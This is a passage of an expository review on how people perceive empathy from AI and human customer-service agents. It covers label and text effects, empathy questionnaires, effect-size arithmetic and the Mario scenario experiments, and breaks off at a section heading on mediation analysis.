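# Perceived empathy of AI and human service agents, and whether personalisation closes the gap

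## What is compared, and what personalisation means here

Perceived empathy is how far a person seeking help feels that whoever answers understands, shares or cares about their situation. AI systems now give many of the answers that nearly always came from human employees at the help desks of shops, banks, hospitals and public offices. Researchers in marketing, psychology and computer science have compared how people rate the two. Some studies find that people perceive less empathy from the AI, and others find that they perceive more. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things under the same names.

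### Service encounters and service recovery

Suppose a customer, Ms Brandt, receives a washing machine with a long scratch across the door and writes to the retailer's help desk. Her exchange with whoever answers is a service encounter. Older definitions confined the term to a human customer and a human employee. *Frontline encounters of the AI kind* (Robinson, Orsingher and colleagues, 2020) widened it so that either party can be an AI system, which gives four combinations, including one in which both are. Research on perceived empathy needs only the two with a human customer, in which either an employee or an AI system serves Ms Brandt. The term extends easily to a patient who writes to a clinic or a citizen who writes to a tax office, and it has to, because many of the most careful experiments come from health care and emotional support.

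Robinson and colleagues also coined the term "counterfeit service encounter" for an exchange in which one party does not know that the other is a machine. They cite a 2017 report that half of the customers who had dealt with AI were unaware of it. So Ms Brandt may be wrong about whether a person or a machine is answering her in ordinary business, not just in an experiment.

The retailer's response to the scratch is service recovery. The review *Service Recovery* credits Grönroos (1988) with the usual definition, the actions a provider takes in response to customer complaints. *A Model of Customer Satisfaction with Service Encounters Involving Failure and Recovery* (Smith, Bolton and Wagner, 1998) divides those actions into the level of compensation, the speed of the response, whether there is an apology, and whether the company or the customer makes the first move. *Breaking The Mold* (Grégoire,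 Gelbrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader definition, in which any affected party can carry out a recovery, even a fellow customer or the complainant with a chatbot's help. The older definition is enough for comparing a company's agents.

Grégoire and colleagues do distinguish between repairing the emotional consequences of a failure and repairing the practical ones. An apology may ease Ms Brandt's annoyance, but only a new door or a refund deals with the scratch. If the employee in a study offers her £50 and the chatbot only apologises, she will probably prefer the employee, but her preference will be very weak evidence about empathy. A controlled comparison keeps the remedy the same and varies only the agent or the words.

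### The components of empathy

Most researchers divide empathy into three components, which Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) define in a typical way in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. Cognitive empathy is the capacity to recognise another person's state of mind. Affective empathy, which they call emotional, is the capacity to share the other person's feeling. Motivational empathy is an interest in the other person's wellbeing that inclines one to help. An employee who works out that Ms Brandt minds the scratch less than the second morning off work shows cognitive empathy. Feeling a little of her irritation is affective empathy, and wanting to spare her a third morning is motivational empathy.

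Researchers classify the components of empathy differently. *Artificial empathy in marketing interactions* (Liu-Thompkins, Okazaki and Li, 2022) divides empathy into perspective-taking, empathic concern and emotional contagion (catching another person's emotion), and counts concern as affective. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study of office workers' conversations with chatbots, counts accurate recognition of a user's emotions as affective, whereas Festor and colleagues count it as cognitive. A high affective score can therefore mean that the agent correctly identified the customer's feeling, or that it seemed to share it. The psychologist Mark Davis, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, regards this as a general problem with the word "empathy". Davis and co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption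 that two phenomena are the same because they share a name.

The components of empathy also differ in how hard they are to build. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues adopt an account in which emotional contagion is the automatic core of human empathy and perspective-taking is an outer layer that takes effort. They argue that this order reverses in a machine, because software can model preferences and goals from data far more easily than it can catch a mood.

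### Why the machine's feelings are left out

These studies concern how people perceive empathy, so none of them has to establish that an AI system feels anything. Ms Brandt rates the response she received. Suh and colleagues say explicitly that their affective dimension concerns behaviour a user can observe, regardless of any inner resonance in the agent. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, likewise ask how recipients perceive a language model's expressions of empathy and decline to debate whether the model can be empathic.

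The same restriction applies to human agents, though researchers mention it less often. Service work involves what Robinson and colleagues, following earlier research, call surface acting, in which employees display warmth that their job requires but that they do not feel. A customer who rates such an employee as very caring is also rating a performance.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, report a serious objection from some critics, who consider AI's expressions of empathy deceptive because AI can neither share an experience nor want to relieve suffering. They accept that AI lacks these capacities, but argue that whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for is worth studying separately. That seems right methodologically, but it does not settle whether a company ought to deploy such expressions, and Inzlicht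 and colleagues themselves call it dishonest to do so without disclosure.

Research still considers beliefs about the machine's inner life, as a possible cause of the ratings. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), most of the 21 American chatbot users interviewed held that AI does not resonate or care as a person does, even where they credited it with understanding. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers one explanation of why this might matter. On this view, human empathy gives its recipient reason to expect closeness and commitment later, and the same words give less reason to expect this once they take little effort or are automated. The idea comes from research on personal relationships and may apply less to a help desk, where few customers expect a lasting bond with whoever handles the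 complaint.

### Four kinds of agent

The term "AI agent" covers very different systems. A scripted chatbot chooses among messages that people wrote in advance, either by following rules or by guessing what the customer wants. Its expressions of sympathy are therefore written by people, and every customer with a scratched appliance may get the same ones. A chatbot built on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, writes a new reply each time. It can mention Ms Brandt's second morning off work even though no one at the retailer anticipated that detail.

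Blümel and Jha (2023), in *Designing a conversational AI agent*, use "conversational AI agent" for systems that take in speech or text. This is convenient for managers but awkward for research on empathy, because pace, pitch and hesitation convey feeling on the telephone and are absent from a typed chat. Findings about voice agents may therefore not apply to text chat, or vice versa.

Human employees assisted by AI are harder to classify. *Personal touch in digital customer service*, a review, lists conversational analytics, conversational coaching and chatbots as software that works alongside service staff. Coaching software may propose a sentence and leave the employee to decide whether to send it, so a reply signed by the employee may be partly the software's work. The experiments in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) found that suspecting AI involvement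 lowers the empathy people perceive in replies attributed to humans.

In practice, help desks also pass customers from one kind of agent to another. Blümel and Jha tested nine deployed systems by posing as customers or using their own accounts. When they told the chatbot at Monzo, a bank, that a debit card was not working, it transferred them to an employee, who continued without repeating the earlier questions. A satisfaction score collected at the end of such a chat reflects the customer's experience with both agents.

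AI systems have changed faster than the research on them. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues, writing in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, described AI marketing agents as often seeming cold and uncaring. Festor and colleagues' 2026 paper used advice texts from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, and Wenger and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o. Most published experiments used scripts or models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their findings about wording are a poor guide to what a current system would write. Findings about how people react to the word "AI" alone depend instead on public attitudes, which may change at a different pace or in a different direction.

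### The text effect and the label effect

Suppose a group of customers reads this apology: "I'm sorry that your washing machine arrived with a scratch. That is not what you paid for." Half see it signed "Daniel, customer care", and the other half see it signed "virtual assistant". The label effect is any difference in the average rating between the two halves. Because the words are identical, that difference comes from who the customers believe wrote them.

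Suppose that Daniel and an AI system each write an apology, and readers see both with no signature or both with the same one. Any difference in the ratings then comes from the wording, which is the text effect. A crossed design measures both effects by showing each text under each name. The ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Who wrote the apology | Signed "Daniel, customer care" | Signed "virtual assistant" |
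|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| The AI system | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Under either name, the AI system's text scores 0.4 points higher than Daniel's. Either text scores 0.5 points lower under the AI system's name than under Daniel's. A company that signs each message with its true author's name compares only Daniel's text under his name (5.0) with the AI system's text under its own (4.9), a difference of −0.1 that combines the two effects. The same two apologies can therefore support three different conclusions, all correct. An experimenter who hides the signatures would report that AI is more empathic, one who changes only the signature would report that it is less empathic, and the company would conclude that the choice of agent hardly matters.

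In real data, the "virtual assistant" signature might lower perceived empathy more for one text than for the other. A study would then have to report the label effect separately for each text.

Researchers have several names for this pair of effects. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, call them "dueling effects", and an Association for Psychological Science article calls them the AI advantage and the AI penalty. Wenger and colleagues use "label effect", while Festor and colleagues speak of source and label. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies Ong and colleagues' review, treats the two effects as separate research questions. Neutral terms are preferable because "advantage" and "penalty" presuppose the direction of the result.

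### What counts as personalisation

Blümel and Jha use Tuzhilin's (2009) definition of personalisation, in which a provider tailors what it offers to a customer using knowledge about that customer, in a given context and with some goal in mind. This definition is broad enough to include product recommendations and advertising. In help-desk replies, four practices are called personalisation, and they require very different things of the agent.

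The simplest is to use the customer's name. "Dear Ms Brandt" needs one field from a database and shows no grasp of her problem.

An agent can also draw on her history or account details: "I see that we delivered the machine on Tuesday, and that we had already missed a delivery in May." To do this, the agent needs access to her records and has to pick out the entry that matters.

Another form of personalisation is responding to the customer's particular circumstances. Suppose Ms Brandt has mentioned that she lets the flat and new tenants move in on Friday. The agent might explain that the scratch does not affect the machine, so the tenants can use it from Friday and a fitter can replace the door later. The company's records contain nothing about the tenants, so the agent has to take that fact from the conversation and work out what it implies for the repair, which scripts usually fail to do.

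Language matching changes the form of a reply but not its content. If Ms Brandt writes three short, informal lines, the agent answers briefly and informally. *Personal touch in digital customer service* is mainly about such adjustments. It proposes that agents vary how strongly they express a conversation style according to what they know about the customer, the type of service and how much freedom they have in how they communicate. Blümel and Jha use the term relational personalisation for adapting the communication, rather than the product, to the individual.

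Generic empathic wording is not personalisation. A rough test is whether a sentence would suit the next customer with a scratched washing machine equally well. "I completely understand how frustrating this must be" acknowledges a feeling, but it would suit both customers. An experiment can easily mix generic empathy with personalisation. If one group reads a curt reply and another reads a reply with a name, an order history and a line of sympathy, researchers cannot tell which of the three caused a higher rating for the second reply.

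Some definitions of empathy overlap with personalisation. Suh and colleagues include continuity across a conversation and attention to context among their dimensions of empathy, and Liu-Thompkins and colleagues count inferring a customer's preferences as part of perspective-taking. Under such definitions, a tailored reply is almost automatically more empathic. If empathy means only that the customer feels understood and cared for, tailoring is a possible cause of empathy, and an experiment could find that tailoring has no effect.

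That leaves two questions. Do people perceive less empathy from an AI agent than from a human one, and if so, is that because of the wording or the label? And does tailoring shrink the difference? Tailoring narrows the gap only if the human-AI difference is smaller with it than without it. Higher ratings for a chatbot that uses Ms Brandt's name don't show this, because Daniel can use her name too and may gain just as much. Where readers already prefer the AI system's wording, as in the invented table, the only deficit tailoring can offset is the one that comes with the AI label.

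## How perceived empathy is measured

Whether personalisation narrows the empathy gap between AI and human agents depends partly on the questionnaire, because some questionnaires count personalised service as empathy. It also depends on who fills it in, since a customer, a stranger reading the transcript, a bank's own specialist and a language model may all score the same reply differently.

### Scales from service research

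*SERVQUAL* (Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry, 1988) became the standard questionnaire for service quality. It has 22 statements in five groups: tangibles (equipment, premises and the look of the staff), reliability, responsiveness, assurance and empathy. Customers rate from 1 to 7 what firms of that kind should offer, then what this firm does offer, and the score is the second rating minus the first. This subtraction could mislead anyone who collected expectations separately for each kind of agent. If a customer expects 3 from a chatbot and rates it 4, the chatbot scores +1, while an employee she rates 6 after expecting 7 scores −1, even though she rated the employee higher.

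The questionnaire defines empathy as "caring, individualized attention" and measures it with five negatively worded statements, so researchers reverse the ratings. Two of the statements are almost the same: "XYZ does not give you individual attention" and a similar one about employees not giving "personal attention". The other three cover knowing customers' needs, having their best interests at heart and keeping convenient opening hours. A tailored reply therefore raises the empathy score almost by definition, and a chatbot that answers at night may gain on opening hours without seeming caring. The questionnaire counts opening hours as empathy because Parasuraman and colleagues began with ten dimensions, found that customers' ratings of access and of understanding the customer overlapped, and merged the two. The statement closest to the everyday meaning of empathy, that the firm is "sympathetic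 and reassuring" when customers have problems, counts towards reliability.

More recent experiments use shorter scales about the agent rather than the firm. *The feeling skills gap* (Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on voice agents that used four statements adapted from *Tailoring to customers' needs* (Wilder, Collier and Barnes, 2014), a study of frontline employees who tailor their service to the customer. The agent was called Mario whether he was a person or a machine. Participants rated whether Mario tries to empathise with customers' feelings, finds it easy to see things from their perspective, tries to put himself in their shoes and tries to understand their point of view.

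Three of these four statements concern perspective-taking and none concerns caring, so the total mostly measures cognitive empathy. Three of the four contain the word "tries". Someone who believes software cannot try to do anything has a reason to disagree with those three whatever Mario says, so the scale may be particularly sensitive to the label.

Adapting a scale for a new rater can also fail. Delcourt (2016) criticises earlier service researchers for giving customers an adapted version of a self-report emotional-intelligence scale. Customers could not report on two of its four dimensions.

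### Single ratings and separate components

The simplest method is to ask raters a single question about how empathic a reply was. This suits studies in which people rate hundreds of texts, but each rater has to decide what empathy means, and one may judge accuracy while another judges kindness.

Festor and colleagues instead used one statement each for cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy, with answers from 1 to 5. The cognitive statement was "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". The emotional statement was that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations", and the motivational one was that the author seems motivated "to engage empathetically". In their first experiment, readers rated AI-written advice higher than human advice on cognitive and motivational empathy, with no reliable difference on emotional empathy, a pattern that a single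 overall rating would have hidden.

The wording still has problems. "Emotions or situations" combines two questions, and a reader may reasonably doubt that an AI has been through a break-up but still find its advice full of feeling. The motivational statement contains the word "empathetically", so raters have to rely on their own definitions of empathy.

### Scales written for AI systems

Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* from interviews with 18 experts, mostly in human-computer interaction. They drew 100 candidate statements from the interviews, then cut them to ten using expert ratings, a focus group and several rounds of statistical analysis. Users rate their agreement with each statement on a slider from 0 to 100. Six statements measure "emotional responsiveness" (e.g. "The system sympathized with me") and four measure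 "understanding and trust" (e.g. "The system understood my needs"). One of those four is "I trusted the system", so a customer who distrusts AI gives it a lower empathy score even if she found the reply kind.

None of the statements in PETS is about tailoring. The experts gave "The system was personalized to me" low relevance ratings, and statements about the user's preferences and past experiences were dropped at the statistical stage. This makes PETS better suited than SERVQUAL to testing whether tailoring raises perceived empathy. "The system cared about me" was also dropped, so the scale covers motivational empathy only thinly.

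PETS separates empathic from non-empathic systems very clearly, but the test was easy. Participants watched either a talkative robot or voice assistant that offered emotional support, or a plain app that did a similar job without it. The difference between two polite apologies for a scratched washing machine is much smaller. The scores were stable, however. When 51 people rated the scenarios again after 12 weeks, the two sets correlated at 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues, 2025) has since added a German version. The main limitation for comparisons with human agents is that the statements are about "the system". There is no evidence yet that people read them the same way if a researcher replaces this with "the employee".

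Suh and colleagues built the AI Empathic Behavior Scale, which has seven dimensions with one statement each. The help-desk examples below are invented.

| Dimension | What the agent demonstrates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognising the user's feelings | "You sound fed up with waiting." |
| Cognitive understanding | Grasping the user's aims and point of view | "So the date matters more to you than the refund." |
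| Response appropriateness | Adapting the response, including when to give advice | Asking whether she wants options or a decision |
| Prosocial expression | Concern and a wish to help | "I want to get this sorted out for you." |
| Interest | Curiosity and attention | "How far down the door does the scratch run?" |
| Contextual understanding | Taking account of the user's own circumstances | "You live two hours away, so I'll book the fitter for a day you're there." |
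| Relational continuity | Recalling earlier exchanges | "Did the hose we sent in March fit?" |

The last two dimensions are the ones that overlap with personalisation, so a study of tailoring should report them separately from the other five.

Suh and colleagues used the scale to collect SENSE-7, a dataset in which 109 employees of a large technology company rated their 695 conversations with chatbots built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The employees then ranked the dimensions by importance. Cognitive understanding came first most often, followed by response appropriateness and affective understanding. Suh and colleagues conclude that users particularly value being understood and getting tailored replies. The evidence on tailoring comes largely from written comments. One participant, who had described feeling sad, complained of a generic response, and another felt heard when the chatbot remembered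 that the dog's walks had become shorter. However, context and continuity ranked below the top three. Suh and colleagues also did not vary tailoring on its own or include a human agent, so their data can show that users like tailored replies but not that tailoring closes a gap.

Participants in this study rated each reply and the whole conversation. They considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies, yet a conversation with at least one poor reply scored about 0.66 points lower overall, on a five-point scale, than a comparable conversation without one. Experiments in which people judge one isolated message cannot detect this difference.

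### Who gives the rating

The customer is the natural judge of perceived empathy, and knows things that the transcript leaves out. One participant in Suh and colleagues' study marked replies down for not including videos but had never told the chatbot they wanted any, so someone reading the conversation afterwards could not have predicted the rating.

Many experiments use onlookers rather than actual users. Festor and colleagues' participants read advice meant for somebody else, and Carrilho and colleagues' participants imagined being the customer. Even Schmidmaier and colleagues, who argue that users should do the rating, tested PETS on people who read, heard or watched scenarios. Onlookers make a crossed design much easier, because many people can rate the same text under different labels, but they don't have the problem the text addresses.

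Companies tend to have their own experts rate empathy. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an AI agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and then routes them to the right team. Specialists at the bank chatted with it as a customer might and answered yes or no on ten criteria, including empathy. They can judge whether the agent follows policy, but they may not perceive its empathy as someone who has just lost their savings would. Yes-or-no answers also can't show whether one passing agent seemed more empathic than another.

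The bank also had GPT-4.1 rate conversations. The model's ratings matched the human raters' 79% to 92% of the time on objective criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer might feel frustrated. Agreement of 60% can be close to chance, since two judges who each said yes to 70% of conversations at random would agree on about 58% of them.

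Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o use the seven definitions to predict users' own ratings of 672 conversations. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. After rounding to the five levels, the model was right 48.7% of the time, while always guessing "very good", the most common rating, would have been right 47% of the time. The model came within one level 96% of the time, but this is also a weak result because users rated 90% of the conversations good or very good. Based on Suh and colleagues' counts, always guessing "good" would have come within one level 97% of the time.

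A third comparison, *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025), examined how much empathy people and GPT-4o reported for the tellers of personal stories. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.25 for overall empathy and close to zero for the cognitive component, and GPT-4o gave higher ratings throughout. These ratings are only indirect evidence of how well models judge empathy in customer service, because they describe the rater's own empathy for a storyteller rather than the empathy a customer perceives in an agent.

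Newer models may judge empathy better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but no model has access to expectations the customer never typed. For now, a model's empathy score is reasonable for screening drafts but a poor substitute for asking customers.

### Warmth, satisfaction and customer orientation

Studies often report ratings of qualities that are related to empathy but distinct from it. One is warmth, an impression of friendliness and good intentions. A cheerful agent who thinks Ms Brandt is complaining about the colour of her machine may seem warm, but has not understood her.

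People can also perceive more empathy in an agent without liking it more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 people from a Singapore university spend five days chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five days keeping a journal. The average perceived empathy score (PETS) was 67.8 after the chatting and 51.6 after the journal. Likeability (3.73 against 3.77 out of 5) and trust, which was measured on a separate scale, hardly differed.

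Satisfaction covers the whole encounter, including the remedy, so it can be high even when the customer perceived little empathy. In Carrilho and colleagues' second experiment, the human-AI gap on a nine-point scale was 0.54 for satisfaction, less than a third of the 1.70 gap for empathy.

Customer orientation, the impression that a provider puts customers' needs first, is harder to separate from empathy. The gap there was 0.65, so participants did distinguish the two. But one orientation statement, "Mario had my best interests in mind", is nearly the same as one that SERVQUAL counts as empathy. Another concerns finding out the customer's needs, and both SERVQUAL and PETS count understanding needs as empathy. Two studies can therefore report opposite results for "empathy" because the statement that decides the result counts as empathy in one study and as something else in the other.

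### Reliability

Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, a number normally between 0 and 1 that rises as people's answers to a scale's statements vary together more closely. A high alpha does not show that the scale measures empathy, because answers can also vary together when they reflect something else, such as a general good impression of the agent.

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 1988 that high reliability is necessary for a valid scale but not sufficient. Alphas, which measure reliability, are nearly always high in this field. Ho and colleagues found 0.96 and 0.97 for PETS. Carrilho and colleagues report 0.92 and 0.96 for the four-item scale in their first two experiments, but give two inconsistent values for the third, 0.84 and 0.94. All these values are well above the usual threshold of 0.7.

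A high alpha also does not mean that the parts are interchangeable. Alpha was 0.96 for the seven SENSE-7 ratings of individual replies, yet users rated 8.4% of the replies they scored on every dimension as poor on one dimension and good on another. For a given average correlation, alpha also rises with the number of statements, so ten statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give about 0.91, nearly the same as the roughly 0.92 from four with an average correlation of 0.75. A single-item rating has no alpha, which makes it harder to check but not necessarily worse.

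### Effect size

Carrilho and colleagues used a seven-point scale in their first experiment and a nine-point scale in their second, so the raw gaps are not comparable. Dividing each gap by the spread of individual ratings gives the standardised mean difference, d, which can be compared across the two experiments.

Papers often omit d but report a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The one can be worked out from the other. Suppose that two groups of n people give average ratings that differ by D, and that the standard deviation within each group, the usual measure of spread, is s. Then

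d = D / s

t = D / (s√(2/n))

and so d = t√(2/n). The test has df = 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is close to 2n unless the groups are small. Replacing n with df/2 gives

d ≈ 2t / √df

For perceived empathy in the second experiment, the absolute value of t was 4.856 with 130 degrees of freedom, so d is about 2 × 4.856 / √130, or 0.85. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average participant who dealt with the human Mario gave a higher rating than about 80% of those who dealt with the AI. The same formula gives 0.96 for the first experiment, where the raw gap was slightly smaller (1.63 points against 1.70) but the rating scale was shorter.

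The formula works only for separate groups of roughly equal size. In Ho and colleagues' study, each participant took part in both conditions, and the reported d of 0.74 is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Putting their t of 5.36 into the formula would give 1.5, about twice the reported figure.

### Gap closure

Gap closure is the amount by which personalisation reduces the difference in perceived empathy between human and AI agents. The following ratings are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

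| Reply | Human agent | AI agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Personalised | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Personalisation halves the gap in perceived empathy, from 1.6 points to 0.8, because it raises the AI agent's score by 1.2 points and the human agent's by only 0.4.

Suppose a company tests only its new personalised chatbot against its employees' existing generic replies. The chatbot scores 5.2 and the employees 5.6, so the company announces that personalisation has cut the gap by three quarters, to 0.4. But only the chatbot's replies were tailored, even though the employees could have used the same customer records to tailor theirs.

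Testing the AI alone would show only that its score rose from 4.0 to 5.2. If personalisation also raised the employees' score from 5.6 to 6.8, the gap would still be 1.6. An experiment therefore needs all four combinations of agent and reply type, and it needs to test directly whether the gap differs between generic and personalised replies. A statistically significant gap for generic replies and a non-significant one for personalised replies are not enough to show that personalisation narrows the gap, because the two gaps may barely differ.

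Even when a study tests both AI and human agents with and without personalisation, the limit of the rating scale can make the gap appear to close when it hasn't. Participants who already give the human agent 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale have little room to rate it higher, while the AI's lower ratings have plenty of room to rise. Researchers can check for this by counting the ratings at the maximum.

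Gap closure also takes many more participants than the gap itself. Take a generic gap of d = 0.85, and suppose that researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If each person rates one reply, the approximate numbers are:

| What the study should detect | Size of the effect (d) | People per group or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
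| The gap itself | 0.85 | 22 | 44 |
| Full closure | 0.85 | 44 | 176 |
| Half closure | 0.425 | 174 | 696 |

The first row uses n ≈ 15.7 / d², where n is the number of people per cell. The amount by which personalisation closes the gap is a difference between two differences, each with its own sampling error, so the number needed per cell doubles to 31.4 / d². Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people again. A study with 40 people per cell could easily detect the original gap but would probably miss a halving of it, so a null result from such a study is weak evidence about whether personalisation works.

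These figures are based on the number of participants and don't account for variation between texts. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, differences between the texts accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. A study with one script per experimental condition can't show whether its result would hold for a differently worded apology, even with 700 participants.

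## Scenario experiments in which only the agent's label changes

To measure the label effect alone, researchers often ask people to imagine a service problem and then read or hear a script in which an agent resolves it. They tell a random half of the participants that the agent is a person and the rest that it is an AI system. Everyone gets the same apology, explanation and remedy, so the text effect can't explain any difference between the groups.

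### The call with Mario

Carrilho and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. In the first, participants imagined that a household appliance they had ordered online had arrived with deep scratches, and read about a phone call with an agent called Mario. Mario apologised, explained what had happened, arranged a replacement and offered a €15 gift card. The researchers based his lines on a real script from Portugal's largest online retailer. The call took five minutes and the new appliance came within two hours, which is faster than most customers could expect.

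Participants who read that the agent Mario was a voice AI rated his empathy 1.63 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who read that he was human. The 130 participants were Portuguese volunteers from social media, and about 95% of them were women. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within this group, but if men and women react differently to AI, the result mostly describes women.

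The human version also described Mario rather vaguely as "a first-line assistant", which could be software. Participants who read it rated their agreement with the statement that he was an AI assistant at 3.19 out of 7 on average. Such doubts would normally make the measured gap smaller than it would be if participants were sure whether the agent was human or AI.

The second experiment, with 132 paid American participants split almost evenly between men and women, used the clearer phrase "a human agent". After reading the text, both groups heard the same recording of Mario's lines. Participants had little doubt about the label this time. On a nine-point scale, the human group gave 8.27 to the statement that Mario was human, and the AI group gave 1.29. Perceived empathy was 1.70 points lower for the AI, so the label effect persisted when people heard a voice. The experiment can't show whether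 the voice made the gap larger or smaller, because everyone heard it.

Carrilho and colleagues also measured several other outcomes. The table shows how far the AI's average fell below the human's, with d in brackets.

| Rating | First experiment (1 to 7) | Second experiment (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy | 1.63 (0.96) | 1.70 (0.85) |
| Customer orientation | 0.59 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.48) |
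| Satisfaction | 0.52 (0.46) | 0.54 (0.40) |
| Loyalty | 0.74 (0.62) | not measured |
| Intention to buy again | not measured | 0.49 (0.31) |
| Positive word of mouth | not measured | 0.31 (0.19) |

Empathy has by far the largest gap in both experiments. The word "tries" may count against software. Another possible reason is that the empathy statements are about customers in general, while the customer orientation statements are mostly about the participant ("my needs", "my best interests"). A participant can doubt that software understands customers and still agree that it dealt properly with her scratched appliance.

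The evidence is weaker for what customers would do afterwards. The gap in word of mouth (willingness to recommend the company) was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and the data are consistent with anything from a 0.3-point advantage for the AI to a 0.9-point advantage for the human. For intention to buy again, Carrilho and colleagues report p = 0.039, but from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-sided test they used for the other outcomes in that experiment would give a p-value of about 0.08. The loyalty gap in the first experiment is clear under either test.

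A master's thesis by Gomes (2025), *Empathy's Impact on Patient Satisfaction*, hints at a similar pattern in a public service. Among 216 people who imagined calling Portugal's health advice line, the label had no significant direct effect on satisfaction, but those who gave lower ratings for concern and shared emotion tended to be less satisfied. Two members of Carrilho and colleagues' team supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent check.

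### Feeling tasks and thinking tasks

The third experiment tested whether the label effect depends on the kind of help the customer needs. Carrilho and colleagues distinguish thinking tasks, which require analysis or a set procedure, from feeling tasks, which require emotional understanding. The distinction comes from research on the "feeling economy", the idea that emotional skills gain value at work as machines take over analysis. They predicted that people would rate an AI lower for feeling tasks but not for thinking tasks.

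This time, 308 Portuguese participants imagined receiving a scratched tablet. The researchers paired each label with each of two descriptions, one stressing skills for a feeling task and the other skills for a thinking task.

| Rating and task | Human Mario | AI Mario | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, feeling task | 5.97 | 4.63 | 1.34 |
| Empathy, thinking task | 5.77 | 5.31 | 0.45 |
| Customer orientation, feeling task | 6.41 | 5.94 | 0.47 |
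| Customer orientation, thinking task | 6.08 | 6.18 | −0.10 |

The empathy gap was about two thirds smaller for the thinking task, and the difference between the two gaps was significant in a direct test (p = 0.004). Most of the change was in the AI's ratings, which were 0.68 points higher for the thinking task, while the human's were 0.20 points lower. This shows that the size of the label effect can vary, and the same kind of test, with personalisation in place of the task, is needed to show whether personalisation closes the gap.

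For the thinking task, the AI still scored significantly lower on perceived empathy (p = 0.042), though the gap in customer orientation was not significant. Carrilho and colleagues' conclusion that AI harms customers' evaluations only when the task requires feeling skills therefore holds for customer orientation but not for perceived empathy. A company that gives its AI agent only technical problems should still expect customers to perceive somewhat less empathy.

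It is also unclear what the two descriptions changed. To check that they had worked, the researchers asked participants whether Mario had social or technical skills. They did not ask what the problem required, and the problem was a scratched tablet in both cases. Participants may have doubted that a machine could have social skills, rather than judged it unsuited to an emotional task. If so, the result is more relevant to how a company introduces its AI agent than to which complaints the agent should handle.

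The paper describes the scale in this experiment as having nine points, but says that 7 means "strongly agree". The scale much more likely had seven points, because Carrilho and colleagues report that participants' average rating of the scenario's realism, 4.91, was significantly above the midpoint, which would be 5 on a scale from 1 to 9. On either scale, d works out at about 1.0 for the feeling task and 0.3 for the thinking task.

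*Artificial intelligence service reduces customer citizenship behavior for warm brands* (Guan and Chen, 2023) compared AI and human service in two experiments with 140 and 200 people. AI service reduced customers' voluntary helpfulness towards companies whose brands had a warm image, but not towards those known for competence. This suggests that the AI label does more harm where customers expect warmth, whether because of the task or the brand.

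He and Huang (2026), in *Feeling or thinking?*, ran three experiments on AI customer service in online education, each with 120 people. Participants felt more aversion to an AI that stressed emotional support than to one that stressed analysis, partly because the emotional one seemed less intelligent. Telling participants early that the agent was an AI weakened this effect. The experiments did not include a human agent for comparison. A student choosing a course may find reassurance irrelevant whoever offers it, so the results cannot show that the aversion is specific to AI.

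### Does the label make people feel reduced to parameters?

Carrilho and colleagues attribute the empathy gap to "parametric reductionism", Valenzuela and colleagues' (2024) term for AI reducing rich, personal experiences to a few standard variables that it can process. For example, a customer's ruined weekend becomes a damage code and a compensation band. On this account, customers notice the simplification and find the AI's sympathy hollow.

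Some users do describe AI this way. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees said that a chatbot combines many people's experiences into one and is limited to that "amalgamation", whereas a person's experiences are unique and more nuanced.

Carrilho and colleagues present their experiments as the first empirical demonstration of parametric reductionism, but they did not measure it. None of their published rating scales measures whether participants felt like a number or found Mario's sympathy scripted or insincere. The human and AI versions of Mario also followed the same script, including the gift card, so their replies were equally standardised.

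The ratings are equally consistent with simpler explanations. Participants may believe that machines have no feelings, dislike automated phone lines, or suspect that a company using AI wants to save money. A better test would measure how far people felt reduced to data. It would also vary that feeling by having both human and AI agents either follow a rigid form or respond to the customer's own account. If parametric reductionism explains the gap, personalisation should narrow it when the AI visibly responds to the individual, but none of the three experiments tests this prediction.

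### What the mediation analysis can show

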